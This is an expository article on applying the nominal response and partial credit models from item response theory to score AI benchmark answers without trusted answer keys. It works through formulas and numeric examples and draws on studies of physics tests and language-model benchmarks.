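# Nominal response and partial credit models for scoring AI answers without gold labels

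## What is there to measure when the gold label is missing?

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes from people's answers to tests and questionnaires. Most tests score each answer only as right or wrong, but two psychometric models use more information. The nominal response model uses the particular option a test-taker chose, and the partial credit model uses the amount of credit the answer earned. Both estimate the test-taker's ability. Evaluators of AI systems have begun to borrow such models, which are attractive when there is no trusted answer because, if wrong answers are evidence about whoever gave them, an evaluation might need less knowledge of the right ones. Can these models turn the errors of AI systems into a usable measure of ability when nobody knows the correct answer, or when nobody has worked out which wrong answers are better than others?

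### The parts of a test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of its high-school mathematics questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23.

In testing, the question is called an item, and whoever answers it is a respondent, whether a student, a crowd worker or an AI model. The trusted correct answer, 76, is the item's gold label, and the gold labels of all the items make up the answer key. The other three numbers are wrong options, or distractors. Under binary scoring, a respondent gets 1 for choosing 76 and 0 for anything else.

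Some of the wrong options here are better than others. Someone who subtracts 25 from 100 gets 75, forgetting only that both ends of the list count. No similarly natural mistake leads to 22. A respondent who picks 75 has probably understood the question, while one who picks 22 may well have guessed. But the benchmark has an answer key that doesn't rank the wrong options, so both respondents score zero.

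### Item response theory

The percentage of correct answers depends on which items are on the test. Item response theory, the framework behind most of what follows, is meant to separate the respondents' abilities from the properties of the items. It starts from a table with one row per respondent, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. It has to estimate abilities and item properties together from this table, because an item counts as hard when able respondents miss it, and a respondent counts as able partly by getting hard items right.

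The standard version for right-or-wrong answers is the two-parameter logistic model. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, writes it, for one respondent and one item, in this form:

P(x = 1) = exp[a(θ − b)] / (1 + exp[a(θ − b)])

Here x is the score on the item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and P(x = 1) is the probability of a right answer. The respondent's ability is θ (theta), which nobody observes directly. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is one half. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. The function exp is the exponential.

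If an item has b = 0 and a = 1, a respondent with ability 1 has a 73 percent chance of getting it right, and a respondent with ability −1 has a 27 percent chance. If a is 2.5 instead, the chances are 92 and 8 percent, so a single answer separates the two respondents much better. Fixing a at 1 for every item gives the older Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty.

The exponent can also take the form aθ + c, where c = −ab. Here a is the slope and c is the intercept, which is the log-odds of a right answer at ability zero. The nominal response model extends this form by giving each option of an item its own slope and intercept.

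Under the two-parameter model, two respondents with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates. Suppose each answers 60 of the same 100 items correctly, but not the same 60. The estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items each one got right, so the respondent who got the more discriminating items right receives the higher estimate. The Rasch model would give both the same estimate.

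Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treated up to 192 language models as test-takers and the prompts of eight safety benchmarks as items, counting a safe response as a correct one. They first estimated the item parameters by marginal maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed responses most probable after averaging over the possible abilities. They then estimated each model's ability as the most probable value given its responses, the fitted item parameters and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The resulting abilities are on one scale even when different models have answered different subsets of the items.

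In that study, "ability" meant something like a disposition to respond safely. In this framework, the word only means a respondent's standing on whatever the items have in common. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly warns against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning competence. The same paper also points to a practical difficulty, which is that the precision of the item parameters depends mainly on the number of respondents, and a benchmark may have thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of distinct language models to answer them. Tests for people usually have far more respondents than items.

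### Local independence

The probability of a whole row of the table is the product of the probabilities of its cells. If a respondent gets the first item right, the second wrong and the third right, the probability of that row is P₁ × (1 − P₂) × P₃. This holds only under local independence, the assumption that a respondent's answers to different items are unrelated once ability is fixed.

Answers can still be related in the raw data when local independence holds. Suppose half of a group of language models are strong and get each of two items right 90 percent of the time, while the weak half get each right 30 percent of the time. Over the whole group, each item has a success rate of 60 percent, so if the answers were unrelated, 36 percent of models would get both items right. The actual figure is 45 percent. Among the strong models it is 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), and among the weak ones it is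 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). The answers are therefore unrelated within each half, so local independence holds and the difference in ability accounts for the whole association.

Local independence fails when something other than ability links two answers. Several questions about one reading passage are the standard example, because a respondent who misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. It can also fail when a single number is not enough to describe ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that language models can differ systematically in which items are easier for them. If one model is good at law and another at algebra, their scores on two law items remain associated even when their overall abilities are equal.

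Fitting the whole table also requires assuming that different respondents make mistakes independently. This is roughly true of students in an exam hall, but may not be true of language models trained on overlapping text.

### The objection to right-or-wrong scoring

Everything so far depends on x, and we can't fill in its ones and zeros without the gold label. We still have the table of raw answers, which records the letter each respondent chose for each item. Test theorists were interested in this table long before missing answer keys were a problem, because they thought binary scoring wasted information.

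Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, trace the complaint about partial knowledge to binary scoring's assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks at random. Several researchers had found that students who don't know the answer often use what they do know to choose among the options, and that some of them arrive at a particular wrong one. Tomkowicz and Rogers quote the psychometrician Tatsuoka (1983), who wrote that "wrong responses can be more than just one kind", although binary scoring gives them all a zero. They allow that binary scoring may be the right choice if an examiner considers partial knowledge irrelevant to the ability in question.

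By then a statistical remedy had existed for a decade. In 1972 Bock proposed a model with two parameters for each response alternative in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, and one of his stated aims was to recover information from "wrong" responses. Thissen and Cai, in *Nominal Categories Models*, place it soon after the work of Samejima, whose 1969 models covered answers with some order known in advance. Bock's model was for answers with no predetermined order, and it is called "nominal" because the options are just names. Thissen, Cai and Bock write in *Nominal Categories Item Response Model* that an analyst can use it to discover an ordering of the options or to check whether an expected ordering holds in the data.

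*A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (Masters, 1982) deals with the case where somebody has already ordered the answer categories. Its partial credit model extends Rasch's approach to answers scored in two or more ordered categories, and the number of categories may differ from item to item. For example, a marker might sort solutions to a mathematics problem into wholly wrong, partly correct, mostly correct and fully correct. The model then estimates how much ability it takes to move from each level to the next.

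So the two models require different things of the evaluator before fitting. This matters for AI evaluation, where "no gold label" can describe three quite different situations.

### Known key, ungraded errors

On an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark, the correct option is known and nobody has graded the wrong ones. The MMLU item about the list of numbers is one example. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, taken from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The correct answer is "the Sun", and they interpret choosing the distractor "Saturn" as a sign of partial knowledge. Binary scoring gives "Saturn" the same score as the other wrong options.

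An expert could rank the distractors of one such item in a minute, and the partial credit model would then apply. This is hardly practical at the scale of AI benchmarks. The item bank that Fei and colleagues assembled has 31,554 items with an average of 5.82 options, or roughly 150,000 distractors to grade. The nominal response model doesn't need these grades, because it estimates the standing of each distractor from the respondents who choose it. The evaluator here lacks only a ranking of the distractors, and can still use the gold labels to tell which end of the ability scale is high.

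### No known key

The evaluator is much worse off when no correct option is known. If fifty language models judge an open conjecture true or false, there is nothing to check their answers against. The answers show which models agree with each other, but not whether the majority is right. Whether any statistical model can determine that from the answers alone depends on assumptions the evaluator has to supply.

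Graders have already reached the limits of what they know. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the expert who contributed it. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they at first marked several of its answers wrong. The experts then rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions, which had served as the gold labels. Once they had corrected the errors, the system's answers turned out to be right.

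Older benchmarks have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that had counted as errors. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 cases to the grading or to faulty questions and reference solutions, and four to the AI model. The researchers had picked questions on which every attempt by a single strong model had been marked wrong, which is where a bad key would show up, so the proportion is weak evidence about answer keys in general. It does suggest that having an answer key is less different from lacking one than it seems, especially on the items that strong models appear to miss.

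For some tasks, no person could write even a faulty answer key. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of steering language models towards truthful answers on tasks beyond human capability, including training methods that use no external labels. An evaluator of such a system can't turn to a better-informed grader.

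### Free text

Many of the most important answers are prose, formulas or reports, with no options to choose from. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 written answers to quantitative questions about perovskite solar cells. Language models judged these answers, sometimes with a reference answer computed from 45,441 experimental records and sometimes without.

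Both psychometric models need a fixed set of categories that covers every respondent's answer. A multiple-choice item already has these categories, but with free text somebody must create them by deciding which answers are equivalent, and even this step can go wrong. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. One AI model answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference solution of √6P/18, but the benchmark's automatic grader compared the form of the expressions and gave the answer no credit. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by adding numerical values to their questions, so that every answer was a number or a short list of numbers. That method does not work for a research report or a proof. For the partial credit model, someone must also rank the categories by merit, which is itself a judgement about correctness.

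Free text and a missing key are separate problems. The solar-cell questions had a computed reference answer, so a judge could compare each written answer with it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange for at least two years. None is multiple-choice or came with a known answer. Language models screen the candidate answers, mainly to rule out false ones, and human experts give the verdict. Anyone fitting a nominal response model to these answers would first have to sort them into categories, and would still have no key showing which categories are correct.

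## How does a chosen option become evidence about ability?

Once every answer to an item falls into one of a fixed set of options, the nominal response model (NRM) assigns each option a probability that changes with the respondent's ability:

P(k | θ) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j)

Here P(k | θ) is the probability that a respondent with ability θ picks option k. a_k θ + c_k is a straight line in θ, with the option's slope a_k and intercept c_k, and measures how attractive the option is to that respondent. The exponential makes this number positive. The denominator adds up the exponentials for every option j of the item, so the probabilities sum to one. Machine-learning researchers call this function softmax, and language models use it to turn scores into probabilities for the next word.

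When an item has only two options and the wrong one has a slope and intercept of zero, the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model for right-or-wrong answers.

### A worked item

Suppose an item has four options, of which A is correct, and an earlier fit to many respondents produced the slopes and intercepts below. The last three columns give the probability that respondents of low, medium and high ability choose each option.

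| Option | Slope a | Intercept c | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At θ = 1, the numerator for A is exp(1.0 × 1 + 0.2), which is 3.32. The same calculation gives 2.23 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.20 for D. The four numbers add up to 6.42, so the probability of choosing A is 3.32 / 6.42, or 0.52.

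Respondents with high ability mostly choose A and rarely choose D. At middling ability, the most popular option is B, which is wrong. Option A becomes the most likely choice only when ability is above 0.5.

A slope can be interpreted only relative to the other slopes of the same item. B has a positive slope, but its probability rises from 0.34 to 0.41 and then falls to 0.35 as ability increases, because A has a larger slope. The difference between two options' slopes determines how the odds between them change with ability. Dividing P(A | θ) by P(B | θ) cancels the denominator and leaves exp(0.8θ − 0.4), where 0.8 is the difference between the slopes and −0.4 is the difference between the intercepts. Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.8), or about 2.2.

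As ability rises without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the highest slope approaches one, and the same happens to the option with the lowest slope as ability falls without limit. Penfield considers this a drawback for multiple-choice tests because very weak respondents sometimes guess the right answer, and several variants of the model add guessing.

### From the option back to ability

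The table gives the probability of each option at each ability, but an evaluator knows which option was chosen and wants to estimate the ability. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the prior weight of each possible ability by the probability of the observed option at that ability, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

We assume that only the three abilities in the table are possible and that each has a prior weight of one third. If the respondent chose B, we use the probabilities of choosing B at each ability, which are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.35. They sum to about 1.09, and dividing each by that total gives posterior weights of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32. The same calculation applies to the other options.

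| Observed answer | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| "Wrong" (binary scoring) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Choosing B barely changes the weights. Choosing D makes low ability about seven times as probable as high ability. Binary scoring treats B and D alike, so it gives weights of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.23 for either. These are averages of the weights for B, C and D, based on how often each option occurs among the wrong answers (52, 31 and 17 percent here). Binary scoring therefore underrates the respondent who chose B and overrates the one who chose D.

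A single answer is still weak evidence of ability, even when it is D, because more than a third of the weight remains on middling or high ability. The evaluator therefore needs to combine evidence from many items.

### Why the slopes act as scores

Under local independence, the probabilities of a respondent's answers multiply. Write a_i and c_i for the slope and intercept of the option that the respondent chose on item i, and Z_i(θ) for the denominator of the formula on that item. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

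P(all answers | θ) = exp(θ × Σ_i a_i) × exp(Σ_i c_i) / Π_i Z_i(θ)

The factor with the intercepts doesn't contain θ, so it scales the whole expression equally at every ability and doesn't affect the estimate. The product of the Z_i(θ) does depend on θ, but it is the same for everyone who answered the same items. A respondent's choices therefore affect the estimate of θ only through Σ_i a_i, the sum of the chosen slopes. Two respondents who answered the same items and have the same sum receive the same ability estimate, whichever options they chose.

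In effect, each option is worth as many points as its slope. Suppose a test has three items, all with the parameters of the worked item. One respondent answers A, D and D, which gives 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. Another answers B, C and C, which gives 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.6. The first got one item right and the second got none, but their ability estimates are identical. With the same three possible abilities as before, both have posterior weights of 0.61, 0.32 and 0.06. A third respondent, who answers B every time, has a sum of 0.6 and weights of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.28, and so ranks above the first respondent despite getting no items right. Accepting this ranking requires a lot of trust in the estimated slopes.

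A statistic is sufficient for a parameter when it contains all the information in the data about that parameter. Verstralen (1996), in *Estimating Integer Parameters in IRT Models for Polytomous Items*, puts "sufficient statistic" in quotation marks for the sum of slopes in the NRM. A true statistic depends only on the data, but this sum also depends on item parameters that must be estimated. If the slopes are known in advance, the sum is sufficient in the strict sense. *A Gibbs Sampler for the (Extended) Marginal Rasch Model* meets this condition by treating the slopes as known whole numbers.

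Verstralen also points out that when two options of an item have the same slope, the ratio of their probabilities is constant across all abilities. Choosing one therefore gives exactly the same information about θ as choosing the other. To measure ability, the analyst can merge them into one category, even if one is far more popular.

### Ranking options by slope alone

Each option has two parameters, and it isn't obvious that options should be ranked by slope alone. An older argument for this ranking compares options in pairs. As ability rises, the odds shift towards the option with the higher slope. Smith and Bendjilali (2022), in *Motivations for using the item response theory nominal response model*, extend the argument to the full set of options by asking which ability is most probable once a respondent has chosen option k.

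They take the prior distribution of ability to be a standard normal curve. The most probable ability after the answer, θ_p, lies where the posterior curve is flat, and setting its derivative to zero gives

a_k = ⟨a⟩(θ_p) + θ_p

The term ⟨a⟩(θ) is the average slope of the options, weighted by the probability that a respondent of ability θ chooses each one. In the worked item it is −0.15 at θ = −1, 0.18 at θ = 0 and 0.52 at θ = 1. It always increases with θ, because its derivative is the variance of the slopes at that ability, which is also the Fisher information of the answer. The whole right-hand side therefore increases with θ_p, so an option with a higher slope peaks at a higher ability. The equation no longer contains the intercept. In the worked item, the peaks are at about 0.61 for A, 0.01 for B, −0.43 for C and −0.73 for D.

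The ordering holds for any prior, not only a normal one. Dividing the posterior weights for option k by those for option h cancels the prior and leaves a ratio proportional to exp[(a_k − a_h)θ], so the option with the higher slope moves weight towards higher abilities.

Smith and Bendjilali have a separate reason for leaving out the intercepts, which is that the zero of the ability scale is arbitrary. Analysts usually place it at the average of the group they tested. An intercept only describes how popular an option is among respondents at that zero, so moving the zero can change the order of the intercepts, while the order of the slopes stays the same. In the worked item, B has the highest intercept and A the second highest. Moving the zero down to what was θ = −1 changes the intercepts to −0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and C, and 0.0 for D, so the correct option, A, now has the lowest.

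A rarely chosen option can rank above the most popular one. Smith and Bendjilali fitted the NRM to 22,263 sets of answers to the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a physics test, collected from 14,200 students before and after instruction. Item 14 has eight options. The correct one, E, has a slope of 1.73 and drew 24 percent of the answers. Option A was by far the most popular, with 59 percent of the answers, but its slope is −0.35. Option H drew only 2 percent, but its slope of 0.77 ranks it highest among the wrong options. Option D has the lowest slope, −3.28. The most probable ability is about 1.2 for a student who chose E and about −1.7 for one who chose D.

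The two researchers also note that the NRM has nearly the same form as the physics formula for the probability that a system in contact with a heat reservoir is in a particular energy state. An option's slope corresponds to the energy of the state, and the student's ability corresponds to the temperature of the reservoir. In this analogy, a test estimates one temperature from many small systems, and binary scoring checks only whether each system is in its highest state.

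The reliability of such a ranking depends on how many respondents chose each option. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (Smith, Louis and colleagues, 2019) ranked the wrong options of the same physics test, using a related model that treats the correct option separately. It placed option F of item 14 second among the seven wrong options, while the 2022 analysis placed it sixth. Fewer than one student in a hundred chose F in either data set, and its rank seems to be mostly noise or an effect of the model. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (Smith, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) also found that rankings differ noticeably between data sets, possibly because of the rarely chosen options.

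An option's slope reflects which respondents choose it, regardless of what it states. Smith and Bendjilali can interpret a higher slope as indicating a better answer because they assume that more able students are more likely to choose the correct option on every item. If strong respondents shared a misconception, the option expressing it would also receive a high slope.

### Answers already sorted into levels

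The partial credit model (PCM) numbers its ordered levels from 0 for no credit up to m for full credit. Each move from one level to the next has a step parameter, b_1 for the move from 0 to 1, b_2 for the move from 1 to 2, and so on. If a respondent's answer is at one of two neighbouring levels, k − 1 or k, the probability that it is at the higher one follows the Rasch model with difficulty b_k. As Penfield shows, these conditions together give

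P(k | θ) = exp[(θ − b_1) + … + (θ − b_k)] / Σ_r exp[(θ − b_1) + … + (θ − b_r)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all levels r from 0 to m. Level 0 has no steps to add, so its exponent is zero and its exponential is 1.

Suppose an item has levels 0, 1 and 2 and steps b_1 = −0.5 and b_2 = 1.0. For a respondent with θ = 0, the exponents are 0 for level 0, 0.5 for level 1, and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for level 2. The exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 0.61, which sum to 3.26, so the probabilities are about 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. At θ = 1, levels 1 and 2 both have a probability of 0.45, because the second step is the ability at which those two levels are equally likely.

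A step parameter such as b_2 marks the ability at which two neighbouring levels are equally likely. The difficulty of later stages affects it, so b_2 can't be read as the difficulty of the second part of the task. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show this with an imagined calculation that has three stages. Both versions start with the same addition and division, but one ends with a square root and the other with an integral that almost no 15-year-old could solve. Among students of one particular ability, 45 percent stop at level 1 in either version and another 45 percent reach at least level 2. With the square root, two thirds of those who reach level 2 go on to level 3, which leaves 15 percent at level 2. With the integral, practically all 45 percent stay at level 2. For students of a given ability, b_2 depends only on the odds between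 levels 1 and 2, which are 3 to 1 against level 2 in the square-root version and even in the integral version. The estimate of b_2 therefore differs by about 1.1 between the versions, although the division is the same.

For the same reason, the steps don't have to increase. If the first step in an item with levels 0, 1 and 2 has a higher value than the second, the middle level isn't the most probable one at any ability, but the levels can still be in the right order of merit. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* analyses one such item from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American school survey, where 64 percent of the students were at the lowest level, 1 percent at the middle level and 35 percent at the highest.

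Samejima's graded response model, the older of the common models for ordered levels, models the probability of reaching a given level or any higher one. For each level k from 1 upwards, this is P(X ≥ k | θ) = exp[a(θ − b_k)] / (1 + exp[a(θ − b_k)]), where X is the level of the answer and a is a slope that all levels of the item share. The probability of being exactly at level k is P(X ≥ k | θ) − P(X ≥ k + 1 | θ). With a = 1 and thresholds of −0.5 and 1.0, a respondent at θ = 0 has a probability of 0.62 of reaching at least level 1 and 0.27 of reaching level 2, so the three levels have probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. These differ from the PCM's figures because each threshold here applies to reaching a level or any higher one, whereas in the PCM it applies to a pair of adjacent levels. The thresholds must increase from level to level, because a threshold lower than the one before it would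 give a level a negative probability.

### Equal steps or estimated ones

Muraki's generalized partial credit model gives each item its own discrimination a, by replacing every term θ − b_j in the PCM with a(θ − b_j). The exponent for level k is then a(θ − b_1) + … + a(θ − b_k), and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

k a θ − a(b_1 + … + b_k)

This is a straight line, as in the NRM, with slope ka and intercept −a(b_1 + … + b_k) for level k. So the generalized model is an NRM in which the slopes of successive levels must be 0, a, 2a, 3a and so on. The PCM also requires a to be the same for all items. In the item with steps −0.5 and 1.0, the three levels have slopes of 0, 1 and 2 and intercepts of 0, 0.5 and −0.5.

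Slopes therefore act as scores in these models too. In the PCM, a level's slope is the number of points awarded, so the sum of the chosen slopes is the ordinary total mark, as in the Rasch model. The generalized model multiplies the points on each item by its discrimination before adding them. Muraki tested this change on the school survey, in which 3,679 students had answered 16 mathematics items. Letting the discriminations vary lowered the standard measure of misfit (minus twice the log-likelihood) from 69,688 to 68,748, far more than 16 additional parameters would by chance.

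*A note on the interpretation and simulation of reparameterized intercepts* (Falk, 2021) relates the three models by writing the slope of category k as the item's discrimination times a score s_k. In the NRM, the scores are estimated from the data. Fixing them at 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the generalized partial credit model, and if the discriminations are also equal across items, the result is the PCM.

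A generalized partial credit model could only approximate the worked item with options A to D. In order from D to A, the item's slopes are −0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.0, so the gaps between them are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the model requires equal gaps. The error would be worse if the options were in the wrong order. If a marker had judged D to be nearly right and B hopeless, the model would keep that order and give D more points than B, whereas an NRM fitted to the same answers could rank B above D.

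Ockwell (2015), in *The Generalised Partial Credit and Bock Nominal Response Models*, fitted both models to the answers of 515 students on a science test. Markers had sorted the different kinds of answers to each item into levels. On an item about a picture of the Earth, the generalized model gave slopes of 0.427, 0.853 and 1.280 for levels 1, 2 and 3, with level 0 fixed at zero. The model requires the gaps between slopes to be equal. The nominal response model gave 0.939, 0.753 and 1.831, which places level 2 below level 1. Ockwell takes this as a sign of a problem in the original coding. The evidence for a true reversal is slight, because the two slopes differ by 0.19 and each has a standard error of about 0.16. But nothing in the answers supports the markers' view that level 2 was better than level 1, and the generalized model could not have shown this.

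Estimating the order of the options, instead of fixing it beforehand, requires more parameters. A four-option item needs six under the NRM, four under the generalized model and three under the PCM. Penfield reports stable estimates for the PCM with around 300 respondents. For the NRM, Smith and Bendjilali cite a guideline of ten sets of answers per parameter, which comes to 7,220 for their 47-item physics test. Verstralen considers the NRM to have too many parameters to estimate accurately with fewer than about 3,000 observations per item. Benchmarks with tens or hundreds of language models fall well short of both NRM figures.

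Verstralen proposes a compromise for smaller data sets. The analyst first estimates a whole-number score for each category, for instance from the average total mark of the respondents who chose it, and then holds these scores fixed while estimating everything else. Categories may share a score, and the gaps between scores may differ. Verstralen's example is a seven-item test of skill at korfball, a Dutch ball game. A model that used the level numbers as scores clearly did not fit the data (p = 0.0007). Fit tests for one item suggested that levels 3 and 4 had received too much credit and levels 7 to 9 too little. The method needs far fewer parameters than the full NRM, but total marks are useful for estimating category scores only if most of the initial scores used to compute them were roughly right.

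## How much does the wrong option add to right-or-wrong scoring?

The NRM's extra parameters are worth estimating only if knowing which wrong option was chosen helps us estimate ability more precisely than knowing only that the answer was wrong. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely we can estimate ability from an answer.

An answer is poor evidence of ability if weak and strong respondents are about equally likely to give it. In that case, the logarithm of its probability hardly changes with ability, θ. Fisher information is the square of the rate at which this logarithm changes with θ, averaged over the answers that a respondent of ability θ might give. Under local independence, the information from different items adds up. On a long test, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is one divided by the square root of the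 total information (Drasgow, Levine and colleagues, 1987, *Modeling Incorrect Responses to Multiple-Choice Items with Multilinear Formula Score Theory*). We can therefore express a gain in information as the number of items it would save.

### Information as the variance of the slopes

Under the NRM, the logarithm of P(k | θ) is a_k θ + c_k − log Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the denominator of the formula. The derivative of log Z(θ) is ⟨a⟩(θ), the average slope that Smith and Bendjilali used in ranking the options. The rate of change for option k is therefore a_k − ⟨a⟩(θ), the distance between its slope and the average. Squaring this distance and averaging over the options gives

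I(θ) = Σ_k P(k | θ) × [a_k − ⟨a⟩(θ)]²

This is the variance of the slopes, with each option weighted by its probability at that ability. An item is informative when the options a respondent is reasonably likely to choose have very different slopes.

Binary scoring merges all the wrong options into one category. To see what this loses, write P for the probability of the correct option and Q for 1 − P, the probability of a wrong one. Let a* be the slope of the correct option, m the average slope of the wrong options, and V the variance of their slopes, where both m and V use the probabilities of the wrong options among respondents who got the item wrong. A variance over two groups always splits into a part between the groups and a part within them, so

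I(θ) = P × Q × (a* − m)² + Q × V

The first term is the information from knowing only whether an answer is right or wrong, and the second is the information added by knowing which wrong option was chosen. Correct answers contribute nothing to the second term because there is only one correct option.

The item with options A to D from the previous section gives these figures:

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
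|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wrong answer, Q | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Variance of slopes among wrong options, V | 0.160 | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| Information in correctness | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.247 |
| Added by the wrong option, Q × V | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| Total under the NRM | 0.292 | 0.354 | 0.298 |
| Gain over binary scoring | 97% | 42% | 21% |

On a test of 30 such items, a respondent at θ = 0 would have a standard error of 0.37 under binary scoring and 0.31 under the NRM. Binary scoring would need about 43 items to reach the same precision.

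The wrong options add 0.143 at θ = −1, not much more than the 0.105 they add at θ = 0. The percentage more than doubles, to 97 percent, mainly because right-or-wrong scoring gives so little information about a respondent who gets nine items in ten wrong.

### When the gain disappears

If all the wrong options have the same slope, V is zero and knowing which one a respondent chose adds nothing to right-or-wrong scoring, even if some are much more popular than others. The choice adds information only if the mix of wrong answers changes with ability. In the MMLU item about the length of a list, 75 may be a better mistake than 22, but the distinction helps the NRM only if, among respondents who miss the item, stronger ones choose 75 more often than weaker ones do.

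The added information also shrinks as respondents make fewer errors, because V is multiplied by Q. If a language model gets 95 percent of a benchmark right, the wrong options add only about 0.007 per item, even on items where V is as high as 0.145. In the worked item, the added information shrinks further at high ability because the remaining errors become more alike. At θ = 3, 13 percent of the answers are wrong, about nine tenths of those are B, and the gain over binary scoring falls to 6 percent.

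Drasgow and colleagues give a result that doesn't depend on the NRM. Whatever the shape of the curves linking options to ability, the correct option contributes the same amount to the information under either scoring, so any difference comes from the wrong options. They use Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, to show that recording which wrong option was chosen never reduces the information. This holds for the true curves, but an evaluator only has estimates of them.

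### Do wrong answers on real tests vary with ability?

Tomkowicz and Rogers cite a 1983 study by Levine and Drasgow, in which very able and weak test-takers differed in their patterns of wrong answers to some items. They also cite Bock and several later researchers, who found that taking into account which wrong option was chosen adds precision mainly for people of below-average ability, who make more mistakes.

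Drasgow and colleagues measured the effect on a 30-item arithmetic test that the United States armed forces use to select recruits. They estimated the option curves from the answers of 2,978 young people, without assuming the straight lines of the NRM, and counted a skipped item as another kind of wrong answer. They divided a second sample of 11,914 test-takers into 25 ability bands. The proportions choosing each wrong option in those bands closely followed the estimated curves.

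The wrong options added a moderate amount of information for people of low to slightly above average ability, and little or none for the most able. Both scorings used the same curve for the correct answer, so the entire gain came from the wrong options. Nobody had written those options with this use in mind, and Drasgow and colleagues suggest that deliberate design might produce larger gains.

The same researchers also used wrong answers to detect response patterns that don't reflect a person's ability. They simulated test-takers whose answers to 5 or 10 of the 30 items had been replaced by random choices, as might happen if someone lost their place on the answer sheet. At some false-alarm rates, the best possible statistical test using the chosen options detected more than twice as many of these cases as the best possible one using only right and wrong. The advantage was smaller for simulated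 cheating. When the weakest test-takers had 10 answers changed to correct ones, the test using chosen options detected 61 percent of cases and the right-or-wrong test detected 54 percent, at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. These rates are upper limits, because the tests used the same curves that generated the data.

### Do the ability estimates improve?

More information should mean smaller errors, and simulations can check this because the true abilities are known. Liu, Wang and Xin (2017), in *An investigation of enhancement of ability evaluation*, generated answers to four-option items from an NRM. They estimated ability in several ways, including with the two-parameter model for right and wrong answers, the NRM itself and a nested logit model. The nested model uses a two-parameter model for whether the answer is right and an NRM for which wrong option is chosen. The table gives the average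 absolute error in ability for 2,000 simulated respondents, on a scale where true abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

| Items | Two-parameter model | Nested logit model | NRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.301 | 0.247 | 0.228 |
| 30 | 0.256 | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.165 |

The wrong options clearly helped on short tests, but by 50 items the nested model did worse than binary scoring. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's many parameters, which require more respondents. Their results make that doubtful, because at 50 items the nested model's error was 0.244 with 1,000 respondents and still 0.239 with 4,000. A more likely cause is that the NRM generated the data, and the nested model differs slightly from it. The NRM kept its advantage at every test length, but the simulation favoured it because the slopes ranged from −2 to 2 and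 there was no guessing.

DeAyala and Koch, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, obtained a more mixed result. They simulated two adaptive tests, in which the computer chooses each new item according to the current estimate of the respondent's ability. One test used the NRM and the other used the three-parameter logistic model, which is the usual model for multiple-choice tests. The three-parameter model extends the two-parameter model with a minimum chance of success for even the weakest respondents. For respondents of below-average ability, the NRM's estimates had smaller standard errors and correlated more closely with the true values. For those above average, the NRM had difficulty estimating ability and often failed to converge.

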